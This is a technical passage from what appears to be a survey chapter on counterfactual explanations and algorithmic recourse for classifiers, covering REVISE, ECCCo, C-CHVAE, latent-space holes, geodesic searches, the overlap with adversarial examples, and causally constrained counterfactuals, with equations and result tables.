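With a perfect VAE and a search that never got stuck, REVISE would return realistic counterfactuals even for a bad classifier, which can hide the classifier's flaws. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, demonstrate this with a simple digit classifier and an image of a 9 that is to become a 7. The plain search of Wachter and colleagues returns an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9, while REVISE returns something much more like a real 7. The classifier is highly confident that both are sevens. A person who saw only the REVISE image would think the classifier had learned what a 7 looks like, even though it also classifies an image that is plainly a 9 as a 7.

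To measure this, Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual faithful if it could have come from $p_f(x\mid y')$, the distribution that the classifier itself has learned for the target class. They obtain this distribution from the raw score $a_{y'}(x)$ that the classifier computes for the target class before turning scores into probabilities:

$$p_f(x\mid y')\;\propto\;\exp\bigl(a_{y'}(x)\bigr).$$

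They draw samples from it by starting with a random input and repeatedly moving that input towards a higher score while adding a little noise. They measure a counterfactual's unfaithfulness by its average distance from these samples, and its implausibility, or lack of realism, by its average distance from real examples of the target class.

Their own method, ECCCo, does without a VAE and searches over the features directly:

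$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\ell\bigl(f(x'),y'\bigr)+\lambda_1\,c(x,x')-\lambda_2\,a_{y'}(x')+\lambda_3\,\Omega(x').$$

The third term favours inputs with a high raw score for the target class. The last term, $\Omega$, penalises uncertainty. Altmeyer and colleagues use held-out data to decide how improbable a label must be before they rule it out, and $\Omega$ grows with the number of labels that remain possible. Every term except the distance depends only on the classifier. For the bank classifier that ignores age, no term in this objective would push the age away from its original value.

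They compared the methods on California house-price data, using an ensemble of ordinary neural networks and an ensemble of joint energy models as classifiers. Joint energy models learn to classify and to generate realistic data at the same time. ECCCo+ is a variant that searches only along the main directions in which the data vary. Lower values are better throughout.

| | Unfaithfulness, ordinary networks | Unrealism, ordinary networks | Unfaithfulness, joint energy models | Unrealism, joint energy models |
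|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

For the ordinary networks, REVISE gives by far the most realistic houses but is only slightly more faithful than the plain search. For the joint energy models, it matches ECCCo on faithfulness, so realism and faithfulness need not conflict when the classifier has itself learned what the data look like. REVISE's unrealism is 0.58 for one kind of classifier and 0.59 for the other, so a reader can't tell from the realism of its counterfactuals that the classifiers differ. ECCCo's unrealism falls from 1.94 for the ordinary networks to 0.69 for the joint energy models.

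How much this matters depends on who uses the output. A refused client who wants a reachable record that the classifier will approve can use one found with a VAE, as long as the record is possible and the classifier really approves it. An auditor who wants to know whether the classifier is sound may draw the wrong conclusion from the same output.

The faithfulness scores need some caution. ECCCo has an advantage because it raises the same score that defines the samples it is measured against. Training an ordinary classifier also doesn't require its raw scores to describe a distribution over inputs, and the samples are only one way to define what the classifier has learned. Some differences are also tiny, such as unfaithfulness of 0.243 for ECCCo and 0.248 for REVISE with a simple network on handwritten digits.

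### Counterfactuals as training data

A more practical test of faithfulness is whether a classifier can learn from its own counterfactuals. In January 2026, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, tried this with classifiers that, unlike the others in this section, change in response to the explanations. Each round of training searches for counterfactuals and pairs each one with a real example $x^+$ of the target class. It then adds to the usual training loss a term proportional to

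$$a_{y'}(x_{\text{cf}})-a_{y'}(x^+).$$

Lowering this term reduces the classifier's score for the counterfactual and increases it for the real example. If the classifier accepts unrealistic inputs as members of a class, the search finds such inputs and training lowers their scores. The method also treats unfinished counterfactuals whose changes are still very small as adversarial examples, and trains the classifier to keep giving them their original label.

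The correction can work only if the counterfactuals reveal the classifier's faults. A VAE that makes every counterfactual realistic leaves little to correct, so REVISE is likely to do badly. Altmeyer and colleagues compared REVISE, ECCCo and the plain search as sources of counterfactuals across many settings. ECCCo generally gave the best results and REVISE typically gave the worst. Classifiers trained with REVISE often had less realistic counterfactuals than conventionally trained ones.

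They also trained classifiers on the credit card data that Joshi and colleagues had used, with ECCCo generating the counterfactuals. The counterfactuals came about 10 per cent closer to real examples of the target class. When the training protected age as an immutable feature, the classifier's measured sensitivity to age fell from 0.20 to zero. But the training also removed unrealistic ways to get a better decision, so the share of searches that reached the target decision within the allowed number of steps dropped from 100 to 72 per cent, and with age held fixed, the counterfactuals lay 18 per cent further from the clients.

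The case against REVISE as a source of training examples is plausible, but the evidence is narrow. The researchers compared the three methods on four artificial datasets with two features each. They judged the trained classifiers by counterfactuals generated with ECCCo, which three of them had also developed. That test may favour classifiers trained on ECCCo's counterfactuals.

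## C-CHVAE: a VAE conditioned on features that cannot change

A VAE that generates a borrower's whole record can change their age as easily as their debts. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, avoid this by conditioning the VAE on the immutable features, so that it generates only the rest. They call the method C-CHVAE, for "Counterfactual Conditional Heterogeneous Autoencoder"; the V stands for "variational". "Heterogeneous" refers to records that mix amounts, counts and categories.

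### What the VAE learns

Each record consists of immutable features $x^{\text{fix}}$ and free features $x^{\text{free}}$. The VAE learns the distribution of the free features among people with the same immutable ones. Someone has to decide which features are immutable. For Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset on whether borrowers run into financial distress within two years, Pawelczyk and colleagues fixed age and number of dependants. They treated the number of payments more than 90 days late as free, although borrowers cannot undo a late payment.

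The prior has several centres. Where an ordinary VAE has a single normal distribution around the origin, C-CHVAE has $K$ of them, all equally probable:

$$p(k)=\frac1K,\qquad p(z\mid k)=\mathcal N(\mu_k,I).$$

The encoder estimates which component $k$ a record belongs to and then proposes a cloud of codes for it. With $x=(x^{\text{free}},x^{\text{fix}})$, the bound becomes

$$\log p(x^{\text{free}}\mid x^{\text{fix}})\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{q}\Bigl[\sum_j\log p(x_j^{\text{free}}\mid z,k,x^{\text{fix}})\Bigr]-\mathbb E_{q(k\mid x)}\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z\mid k,x)\,\|\,p(z\mid k)\bigr)\Bigr]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(k\mid x)\,\|\,p(k)\bigr).$$

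The first term rewards good reconstruction, and the second pulls each code towards the centre of its component. The last term penalises confident assignment to one component. With five components, the penalty for complete certainty is $\log 5\approx1.6$, so certainty is worthwhile only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than that. The mixture lets the codes of similar people cluster around a common centre, so a search that starts from one of them reaches similar people first.

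As in REVISE, each column that the VAE generates has its own type of distribution. Pawelczyk and colleagues use a log-normal distribution for positive amounts such as income, a Poisson distribution for counts such as open loans, and a probability for each value of a categorical column. Well-chosen distributions rule out some impossible values, such as a negative income. But in the HELOC dataset of US homeowners' applications for a line of credit, several columns are percentages, and they gave these columns log-normal distributions, which allow values above 100, although their framework also allows distributions with limits.

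Like REVISE's decoder, the decoder also treats the columns as independent given the code. For example, HELOC records how many of an applicant's accounts have ever been 60 days overdue and how many have ever been 90 days overdue. Every account in the second count is also in the first, but the decoder can still return a higher number for the second.

### Growing spheres around a code

After training, the search looks for the smallest change $\delta$ to the applicant's code $z_0$ that alters the decision:

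$$\min_\delta\|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad f\bigl(G(z_0+\delta,\,x^{\text{fix}}),\,x^{\text{fix}}\bigr)\ne f\bigl(x^{\text{free}},x^{\text{fix}}\bigr).$$

The search draws random codes from a thin shell around $z_0$, decodes them, adds the applicant's immutable features and runs the classifier on each resulting record. If any of these records change the decision, the search returns the one whose code is closest to $z_0$. Otherwise it moves outwards to the next shell. If the codes leave the range of values in the training data, the search stops and reports that no counterfactual fits the data. That would be the right answer for the 22-year-old loan applicant, because any working life realistic at that age is too short to change the decision.

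The search needs only the classifier's decisions, so it also works for classifiers without gradients, such as decision trees. The method measures all distances between codes, so nobody has to define a distance between, say, two occupations. But random sampling can miss the closest counterfactual. If 1 per cent of a shell leads to approval, 100 random codes from that shell will all miss that region 37 per cent of the time, and the search will move on to a larger change.

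Measuring distance between codes also hides reconstruction error. A record and its reconstruction share a code, so their latent distance is zero even if the reconstruction omits half the applicant's debts. If the classifier already approves the reconstruction, the search succeeds in the first shell, so C-CHVAE, like REVISE, needs a check on the unchanged reconstruction.

### Three clusters and an empty corner

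Pawelczyk and colleagues illustrate the method with 10,000 points in two dimensions. The points form three round clusters with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier approves a point if its second feature exceeds 6. They compare C-CHVAE with the integer programming method of Ustun, Spangher and Liu and with Growing Spheres, which runs a similar search over the features themselves. For points in the lower right cluster, the other two methods change only the second feature, which moves the point straight up into a corner with no data. C-CHVAE changes both features, and most of its counterfactuals are inside a cluster.

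The paper doesn't give the clusters' centres, but invented ones can illustrate the geometry. If the refused cluster is centred on (8, 1) and the nearest approved cluster on (2, 8), a point at (8, 1) needs to rise by only 5 to reach the boundary at (8, 6). But (8, 6) is five standard deviations from the refused cluster's centre and more than six from the approved cluster's. With about 3,300 points in the refused cluster, the chance that even one lies that far from its centre is about 1 per cent. Moving the point to (2, 7), well inside the approved cluster, takes a change of 8.5.

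But this classifier ignores the first feature, so the impossible point in the corner is more faithful to the classifier than C-CHVAE's counterfactual is. Pawelczyk and colleagues use "faithful" to mean that their counterfactuals are close to real data.

### Measuring realism and difficulty

Two of their measures, which they took from earlier work by Laugel and colleagues, concern realism. They call the first "proximity", but it has nothing to do with closeness to the original input, so "outlier score" is a clearer name. Let $a_0$ be the example nearest to the counterfactual among those that the classifier correctly places in the target class. The score is

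$$P(x_{\text{cf}})=\frac{d(x_{\text{cf}},a_0)}{\min_{x\ne a_0}d(a_0,x)},$$

where the minimum runs over the other correctly classified examples of that class. If the counterfactual is 3 units from $a_0$, and $a_0$ is 0.5 from its own nearest neighbour, the score is 6. A high score marks the counterfactual as an outlier.

The other measure is connectedness. A counterfactual is connected if a chain of points leads from it to a correctly classified example of the target class, with every step shorter than a chosen length $\varepsilon$ and the same decision all along the chain. The result is yes or no, and it depends on $\varepsilon$. For example, a chain can cross a gap of 3 if $\varepsilon$ is 3.5 but not if it is 0.5.

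Pawelczyk and colleagues added a measure of difficulty. Let $Q_j(v)$ be the percentile of value $v$ in column $j$. They compute the total and the largest shift over the free columns:

$$\text{total}=\sum_j\bigl|Q_j(x_{\text{cf},j})-Q_j(x_j)\bigr|,\qquad \text{maximum}=\max_j\bigl|Q_j(x_{\text{cf},j})-Q_j(x_j)\bigr|.$$

In the paper's invented example, a 22-year-old without a college degree could get credit by raising monthly income from \$2,500 to \$10,000 and reducing loans elsewhere from five to two. Income moves from the 40th percentile to the 95th and loans from the 85th to the 65th, so the total shift is 75 percentile points and the maximum is 55. An alternative that reduces card debt from \$5,000 to \$3,500 and raises savings from \$200 to \$600 has a total shift of 40 and a maximum of 20.

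Percentiles put dollars and loan counts on a common scale, but they measure how common a value is, which is of little help in judging how a person could reach it. Suppose 94 of 100 borrowers have never paid 90 days late and another 3 have done so once. Going from one late payment to none is impossible, but it counts as a shift of just 3 percentiles.

### More realistic credit advice is harder to follow

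On Give Me Some Credit, C-CHVAE beat all three rival methods on both measures of realism, by up to 20 percentage points on the outlier score. Its lead in connectedness grew as the allowed step became longer. On HELOC, it also led on both measures at every setting. But its counterfactuals were harder to reach. Their total and maximum percentile shifts were both larger on Give Me Some Credit, and the maximum tended to be larger on HELOC. Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge this tradeoff, which also appears in the loan example in the first section.

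None of the methods compared with C-CHVAE uses a generative model, so the results show that a VAE helps with realism but not that C-CHVAE uses one better than REVISE does. Pawelczyk and colleagues designed the method for any classifier, but in this comparison they explained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. They also don't report how often the search failed to find a counterfactual. If it failed on difficult applicants, leaving them out could make the method's counterfactuals look more realistic.

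Sabu, S and Krishnan (2026), in *PAR*, give evidence that some of the extra difficulty is unavoidable. Their method generates recourse with a neural network and then runs a short local search to remove unnecessary changes. On German credit records, this search cut the average number of changed features from 6.9 to 3.6, but the results became slightly less probable under a model of approved applicants. On Give Me Some Credit and on census records, the search made the advice both shorter and more probable. So a large change can also mean that a method has failed to find a smaller one that is just as realistic.

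Sabu and colleagues object that C-CHVAE checks realism only indirectly. Its VAE gives a bound on a record's probability, and the check for outliers comes only after the search has finished. PAR uses a model that computes this probability exactly, and trains the generator to raise it. Sabu and colleagues also argue that conditioning on immutable features alone is not enough, because two people of the same age may need different changes. This is less of a problem for C-CHVAE, whose search starts from a code that also contains the person's free features.

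### Empty regions of the latent space

C-CHVAE's realism depends on the decoder turning every code the search tries into a believable record. The decoder learns to do this only for codes that the encoder produces during training. *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (2018) describes "holes", regions that are probable under the prior but that training almost never reaches. Codes from these regions typically decode to something unlike the data.

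The training objective does little to prevent holes. Let $q(z)$ be the average of the encoder's clouds over all training examples. The average penalty for distance from the prior then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E_x\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z))\bigr]=I(x;z)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr).$$

Here $I(x;z)$ is the information that codes carry about records, and the last term measures how badly the codes as a whole fit the prior. Suppose the codes avoid a region that holds a tenth of the prior's probability and otherwise follow the prior exactly. The last term is then $-\log 0.9\approx0.105$, compared with the penalty of 2.3 for a single distinctive code in the first section. A small gain in reconstruction is therefore enough to outweigh the penalty for leaving a hole this large.

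More training may not help, because *Characterizing and Avoiding Problematic Global Optima of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) shows that such a mismatch can occur even at the best possible value of the objective. Filtering by the VAE's own probability estimate is no safeguard either, because it can keep bad images and reject real ones. *Distribution Matching in Variational Inference* (2018) generated images from codes that were rare in training. The images looked bad, but on two of the datasets, one of small photographs and one of faces, the VAE assigned them higher probability than real images.

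The severity of the holes depends on the data and the training. *Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization* (2022) found none in plain VAEs for text, but holes appeared when researchers added common fixes for a different fault. *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs* (2025) reports that a very high weight on the distance from the prior nearly eliminates holes but makes reconstruction somewhat worse. At low weights, learning a more flexible prior after training gave much better images. These experiments mostly used codes drawn at random from the prior. A counterfactual search starts from a real person's code, so it may never reach a hole if a small change is enough.

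C-CHVAE's stopping rule does little to keep the search near the training codes, because the box that spans their range can be mostly empty. Pawelczyk and colleagues used latent spaces of six and ten dimensions for their two credit datasets. If the training codes filled a ball that just touched the sides of the box, they would take up 8 per cent of its volume in six dimensions and 0.25 per cent in ten. The search would accept a code anywhere in the remaining space if the classifier assigned the decoded record the desired class.

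Separate clusters cause a further problem that even perfect training can't remove. A decoder is a continuous function, so as a code moves from one cluster to another, the decoded record must cross the gap between them, where records resemble no real person. If the classifier's boundary runs through the gap, the smallest change that alters the decision produces one of these unrealistic records. C-CHVAE can skip the gap because it samples codes instead of following a path, especially if the decoder maps only a thin layer of codes to the gap, as Theobald and colleagues found with images. But a finer search, with thinner shells and more samples, is more likely to find the unrealistic records.

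### Making empty regions expensive to cross

One remedy is to change what counts as a short step in the latent space. Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, use a decoder that gives both a mean $\mu(z)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(z)$ for each record. They design the uncertainty to be small near training codes and to grow away from them. From these they compute a matrix

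$$M(z)=J_\mu(z)^\top J_\mu(z)+J_\sigma(z)^\top J_\sigma(z),$$

where $J_\mu$ and $J_\sigma$ contain the derivatives of the mean and the uncertainty. A step is long under $M$ if it changes the decoded record a lot or leads quickly into uncertain territory. Each step of the search then follows

$$z\leftarrow z-\eta\,\frac{r}{\|r\|},\qquad r=M(z)^{-1}\nabla_z\ell,$$

with $\ell$ the classifier loss and $\eta$ the step size. Suppose the ordinary gradient is (1, 1), the second direction leads into a hole, and $M$ has the value 1 for the first direction and 100 for the second. Multiplying by the inverse gives (1, 0.01), so the search moves almost entirely along the first direction and passes the hole.

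Pegios and colleagues first tested their method on a curved surface with a hole. Plain gradient descent in the latent space crossed the hole, while their method went around it. They then ran both methods on census records, where the target was an income above \$50,000, and on the Give Me Some Credit dataset. The table gives the results after 100 steps without a distance term.

| | Distance to nearest training record | Reached target decision | Immutable features changed per counterfactual |
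|---|---|---|---|
| Census, plain descent | 0.33 | 99% | 1.10 |
| Census, adjusted steps | 0.06 | 96% | 0.98 |
| Give Me Some Credit, plain descent | 0.026 | 100% | 0.98 |
| Give Me Some Credit, adjusted steps | 0.021 | 92% | 0.96 |

The gain is large on the census records and small on the credit data. It may also depend on how they trained the VAE, because they set the weight on the distance from the prior to 0.0001, and low weights make holes severe. Adding REVISE's distance term to plain descent already reduced the census figure from 0.33 to 0.13.

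The last column shows why geometry can't replace conditioning. Age is the only immutable feature in their version of Give Me Some Credit, and both methods changed it in nearly every counterfactual. Reconstruction error alone could cause this, since a decoder rarely returns a person's exact age. C-CHVAE can't change age because it never generates it. Conditioning could be combined with the adjusted steps, but those steps need gradients from the classifier and reliable uncertainty from the decoder. Pegios and colleagues note that existing ways to obtain that uncertainty work only in low-dimensional latent spaces.

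A counterfactual can stay close to the data and still fool the classifier. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, January 2026) distinguishes this problem from the failure to stay close to the data. On photographs of animals, many counterfactuals from Pegios and colleagues' method looked realistic but still showed the original animal. Zaher and colleagues blame the measure of distance, because pixel differences correspond poorly to what people see and an ordinary classifier's features are themselves easy to fool.

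They therefore measure distance with the inner layers $h_1,\dots,h_K$ of a network trained to resist adversarial examples. Their search adjusts a whole path of codes $z_0,\dots,z_T$, from the original image to a real image of the target class. It first keeps both ends fixed and minimises

$$E=\frac{T}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,\bigl\|h_k(G(z_{i+1}))-h_k(G(z_i))\bigr\|^2,$$

where $w_k$ keeps large layers from dominating. This favours a path on which the image changes smoothly in ways that the robust network registers, a shortest path or "geodesic" under the new distance. The search then releases the far end and adds the classifier loss. From time to time it cuts the path back to the point closest to the original that already has the target decision, so the counterfactual moves towards the original without losing its new class.

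Zaher and colleagues tested the method with StyleGAN2, a GAN for high-resolution images. The robust FID in the table is FID computed with a network trained to resist adversarial examples.

| Animal photographs | FID | Robust FID | Reached target decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 18.5 | 50.1 | 98% |
| Pegios and colleagues | 12.9 | 37.8 | 96% |
| Perceptual geodesics | 8.3 | 9.1 | 95% |

REVISE reaches the target most often, so you couldn't see the problem from the success rate alone. The robust distance scores probably favour the new method somewhat, since it also relies on a robust network, though Zaher and colleagues used different networks for the search and the scores. Unlike the other methods, the new method also starts from a real example of the target class. To use it on credit records, someone would first have to find a counterpart to the robust vision network.

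### The same objective as an attack

An attack that produces realistic adversarial examples already existed when Pawelczyk and colleagues published C-CHVAE. Zhao, Dua and Singh's "natural adversarial examples" come from a GAN with a separately trained encoder $I$. The attack encodes an input and searches for the nearest code whose output gets a different decision:

$$\min_{z'}\|z'-I(x)\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(G(z'))\ne f(x).$$

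*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) proves that C-CHVAE has the same objective as the attack if both use the same generator and encoder and no feature is immutable. Without immutable features, C-CHVAE minimises $\|\delta\|$ subject to $f(G(I(x)+\delta))\ne f(x)$, and the proof substitutes $\delta=z'-I(x)$ to get the attack's objective.

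The two random searches may still return different results, so the 2021 paper also bounds the distance between them. Assume that the generator is $L$-Lipschitz, which means that moving a code by some distance moves the output by at most $L$ times as much. If the searches succeed at radii $r_1$ and $r_2$, both codes lie within those distances of the same starting code and therefore at most $r_1+r_2$ from each other. It follows that

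$$\|x_{\text{cf}}-x_{\text{adv}}\|\;\le\;L\,(r_1+r_2).$$

This bound holds for any two codes within those radii, even on opposite sides of the starting point, so it shows close agreement only when $L$ and the radii are small. Pawelczyk and colleagues estimate $L$ with a formula whose value grows quickly with the number of layers. For three layers of 32 nodes and weights of up to 0.5, it gives 4,096. They checked the bound with linear encoders and decoders and found it tight.

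In their other experiments, they used deeper networks and compared which features each method changed most. For every person, they ranked the features by how much each method changed them and computed the correlation between two methods' rankings, where 1 means the same order. The table compares C-CHVAE with the natural attack and with two attacks that follow gradients over the features, DeepFool and one by Carlini and Wagner.

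| Dataset and classifier | Natural attack | Carlini and Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail decisions, logistic regression | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Bail decisions, neural network | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Census income, logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Census income, neural network | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| German credit, logistic regression | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| German credit, neural network | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

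The correlations of 0.90 to 1.00 are less striking than they look, because the experiments made the same assumption as the proof. Pawelczyk and colleagues ran the natural attack on C-CHVAE's own autoencoder instead of a GAN, and they let every feature change. Two searches with the same objective, starting point and decoder should give similar results. The experiments did not test whether C-CHVAE would agree with the attack as Zhao and colleagues designed it. A GAN's latent space is arranged differently from a VAE's, so the nearest code that changes the decision could decode to a very different person. The results would differ more if some features were immutable, since the attack does not hold them fixed.

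Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude by asking whether decision makers who hand out counterfactuals are tricking their own models. For Freiesleben, the objective that explanations and attacks share does not settle that question. Freiesleben distinguishes the two by whether the classifier is wrong about the altered input, which depends on what that input means. They usually also differ in purpose, since an explanation should make the change clear to a person and an attacker often tries to hide it. But Freiesleben does not define them by purpose, because an attacker may also want realistic inputs and a borrower may use an explanation to cheat.

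Freiesleben gives the example of an applicant who gets a loan by claiming to own two more pets than she does, which does not change her ability to repay. The altered record that C-CHVAE produces can likewise reflect either a real change or a false claim. A borrower who pays off a debt matches the record truthfully and may be safer to lend to, while one who only reports having paid it off deceives the bank with the same record.

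The rank correlations cannot distinguish these cases, since they would be just as high if both searches returned only misclassified records. The realism measures from the 2020 paper are more informative because they compare a counterfactual only with people whom the classifier approved and who actually avoided financial distress or repaid their credit. The classifier is more likely to be right about a counterfactual that lies close to such people.

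## Training a VAE to respect causal constraints

C-CHVAE can hold a feature fixed, but some features may change only in certain ways. Age can only increase, for example, and earning a degree takes time. In *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019) trained a VAE to generate counterfactuals that obey such rules. They call a counterfactual feasible if the change from the original input agrees with how features cause one another. Some constraints apply to everyone, while others are personal, such as family ties that keep someone from moving to another city.

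### A generator trained to change the decision

The generator is a conditional VAE with the target class $y'$ as its condition, and it turns the original input $x$ into a counterfactual in one pass. Training minimises

$$\mathbb E_{q(z\mid x,y')}\bigl[d(x,x_{\text{cf}})+\lambda H(x_{\text{cf}},y')\bigr]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z\mid x,y')\,\|\,p(z\mid y')\bigr),$$

where $d$ adds up the absolute changes and $H$ is the validity loss,

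$$H(x_{\text{cf}},y')=\max\Bigl\{\max_{y\ne y'}s_y(x_{\text{cf}})-s_{y'}(x_{\text{cf}}),\;-\beta\Bigr\}.$$

Here $s_y$ is the classifier's score for class $y$, and the scores add up to 1. The validity loss falls as the target class's score rises relative to the highest score among the other classes, until it exceeds that score by $\beta$. In one experiment, Mahajan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.344. With two classes, training then raises the target score only as far as 0.672.

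This objective has the same form as a conditional VAE's bound, except that the distance and the validity loss replace the reconstruction term. Mahajan and colleagues made this change because there are no real counterfactuals to reconstruct, so they assume that the most probable counterfactual is the one closest to the original. No term compares the output with real members of the target class, but on handwritten digits the generator got better IM1 and IM2 scores than the methods of Van Looveren and Klaise.

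### Three sources of constraints

The most demanding version needs a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each feature's value from its causes plus some individual variation. Let $V$ be the features with a known equation and $U$ the rest. The distance becomes

$$d_{\text{causal}}(x,x_{\text{cf}})=\sum_{u\in U}d\bigl(x_u,x_{\text{cf},u}\bigr)+\sum_{v\in V}d\bigl(x_{\text{cf},v},\,m_v(x_{\text{cf},\text{causes of }v})\bigr),$$

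where $m_v$ is the value that the equation predicts on average. Features in $U$ should stay near their original values, while features in $V$ should fit their causes in the counterfactual. If people save 30 per cent of their salary, for example, a counterfactual salary of \$85,000 should come with savings of \$25,500.

Few people can write down such equations, so the second version uses simple rules. For a feature that can only increase, such as age, training adds the penalty

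$$-\min\bigl(0,\;x_{\text{cf},\text{age}}-x_{\text{age}}\bigr).$$

Lowering the feature from 41 to 40 adds a penalty of 1, and raising it from 41 to 46 adds none. For two features that should rise together, Mahajan and colleagues fit a straight line with a positive slope and penalise departures from it.

Their main rule for census records is that education never falls and that more education requires a higher age. But they train for it with two separate penalties, one on falling age and one on falling education. A counterfactual that adds a master's degree without changing age incurs neither penalty, although it breaks the rule they use for scoring.

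The third version learns from feedback. The trained VAE generates counterfactuals $x'_i$, and a user labels each one feasible ($o_i=1$) or infeasible ($o_i=0$). Further training then adds

$$\sum_i\Bigl(o_i-\exp\bigl(-\|x'_i-x_{\text{cf},i}\|^2\bigr)\Bigr)^2.$$

The exponential is 1 when the new counterfactual equals the labelled one and approaches 0 as they move apart. Training therefore moves the generator's output towards feasible examples and away from infeasible ones. A label doesn't identify the feature at fault, so one impossible age moves the output away from the whole record. In the experiments, Mahajan and colleagues used a fixed rule as the complete definition of feasibility, rather than real users' preferences.

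### A master's degree without the years

In one example, the classifier predicts that a 41-year-old man with some college education earns at most \$50,000 a year. The baseline is CEM, a contrastive explanation method that uses an ordinary autoencoder to keep its output close to the data. The table shows one counterfactual from each method, all with a predicted income above \$50,000.

| | Age | Education | Occupation | Marital status | Race |
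|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41 | Some college | Blue-collar | Single | Other |
| CEM | 41 | Master's | Blue-collar | Single | Other |
| VAE with rules | 46 | Master's | White-collar | Married | White |
| VAE with feedback | 44 | Master's | White-collar | Married | White |

The man cannot reach CEM's counterfactual, which gives him a master's degree but leaves his age at 41. If he needs three years to finish a bachelor's degree and two more for the master's, he will be 46 when he graduates. He could have had the degree at 41 only if he had studied earlier. A check for realism would not reject the record, because both values are common and some people have both.

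The VAE with rules outputs an age of 46, which allows him just enough time to earn the degree. The VAE with feedback gives him the degree at 44, two years too early, but still satisfies the rule, which requires age to rise without specifying by how much.

The extra years also make the feasible counterfactual less realistic than the infeasible one. To make the task harder, Mahajan and colleagues kept only low earners over 35 and high earners under 45, so their data contain no high earners aged 46. The classifier still classifies the feasible counterfactual as a high earner, but this prediction is an extrapolation.

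A worse problem is that all six counterfactuals Mahajan and colleagues print for this man, three from each of their two methods, change his race to white. They also make him married and move him to a white-collar job. The feasibility score doesn't reflect these changes because the rule covers only age and education. Markou, Tomaras and colleagues later used almost the same VAE and rules in *A Framework for Feasible Counterfactual Exploration incorporating Causality, Sparsity and Density* (2024), but they left race and gender out of the generator and added a penalty on the number of changed features.

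### How often the rules hold

Mahajan and colleagues tested the three versions on 10,000 artificial records with three features, 10,000 simulated records about Sangiovese grapes, and 15,691 census records. Nearly every counterfactual from every method got the target decision. Their methods satisfied the causal constraints more often than CEM on all three datasets. The version with feedback did best on the artificial data, the one with the causal model on the grape data, and the one with simple rules on the census data. With only 100 labels, the VAE with feedback kept age from falling in nearly 80 per cent of cases.

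CEM scored about 40 per cent on the grape and census datasets and zero on the artificial data. A method can score zero on the artificial data even if it often obeys the rule, because the score there is the harmonic mean, $2S_1S_2/(S_1+S_2)$, of the share of increases that obey the rule and the share of decreases that do. For example, a method that obeys the rule for 90 per cent of increases and for no decreases scores zero.

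The census result supports the paper's central claim that the data alone cannot ensure feasibility. In the selected records, younger people tend to have higher incomes, so a generator that follows the data may make people younger. But these records were selected deliberately. In data where high earners tend to be older, following the data would also tend to satisfy the rule, and CEM might do much better.

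Obeying the rules also had drawbacks. On the grape data, the three versions changed the numerical features more than CEM did. On the census data with the age rule, the VAE with feedback had a worse IM1 score than CEM, although its counterfactuals were feasible more often.

### Why a realistic end point is not a plan

Even a counterfactual that satisfies every rule describes only where a person should end up. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* that this does not tell the person what to do, because acting on one feature changes others. In their example, a bank grants a loan if salary plus five times the account balance reaches \$225,000. An applicant earns \$75,000 and has \$25,000 in the bank. People save 30 per cent of their salary, plus or minus an amount that varies from person to person.

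| | Salary | Balance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 75,000 | 25,000 | 200,000 |
| Counterfactual that changes the balance | 75,000 | 30,000 | 225,000 |
| Counterfactual that changes the salary | 100,000 | 25,000 | 225,000 |
| Result of raising the salary by 10,000 | 85,000 | 28,000 | 225,000 |

The applicant who reads the third row would look for a raise of \$25,000, when \$10,000 is enough because the savings follow. In general, let $m_i$ again be the equation for feature $i$. If the person does not act on that feature directly, its new value is

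$$x'_i=x_i+m_i(\text{new causes})-m_i(\text{old causes}).$$

The applicant has \$2,500 more than the average saver with the same salary. The formula keeps that \$2,500 and gives a balance of \$28,000, whereas the causal distance of Mahajan and colleagues favours the average of \$25,500. With that balance the score would be 212,500, and the applicant would be refused. Mahajan and colleagues argue that the two methods agree on average over many inputs, but recourse has to work for the individual applicant.

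A recommendation can also fail because changing one feature changes others. A farming team might learn that its rice would yield more at a higher altitude. If the temperature drops by one degree for every 100 metres, the move could leave the predicted yield unchanged. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, making a counterfactual's changes guarantees its result only if the changed features affect no others.

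They therefore search for the actions that take the least effort and compute their consequences with a causal model. For a 32-year-old man refused a loan of \$1,938 over 24 months, the nearest counterfactual was to wait six years. Their method suggested waiting one year and borrowing \$800 less, which would shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By their measure, this took 42 per cent less effort. For 50 people, the usual approach took on average 39 per cent more effort than theirs with a logistic regression and 65 per cent more with a decision tree. They calculated these figures assuming that their causal equations, which they fitted by linear regression, are right.

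Karimi and colleagues also separate features that a person can act on directly from features that change only as a result of other changes, such as a credit score. A counterfactual with a higher score is realistic if many people like the applicant have one, but the applicant would have to change something else to get it.

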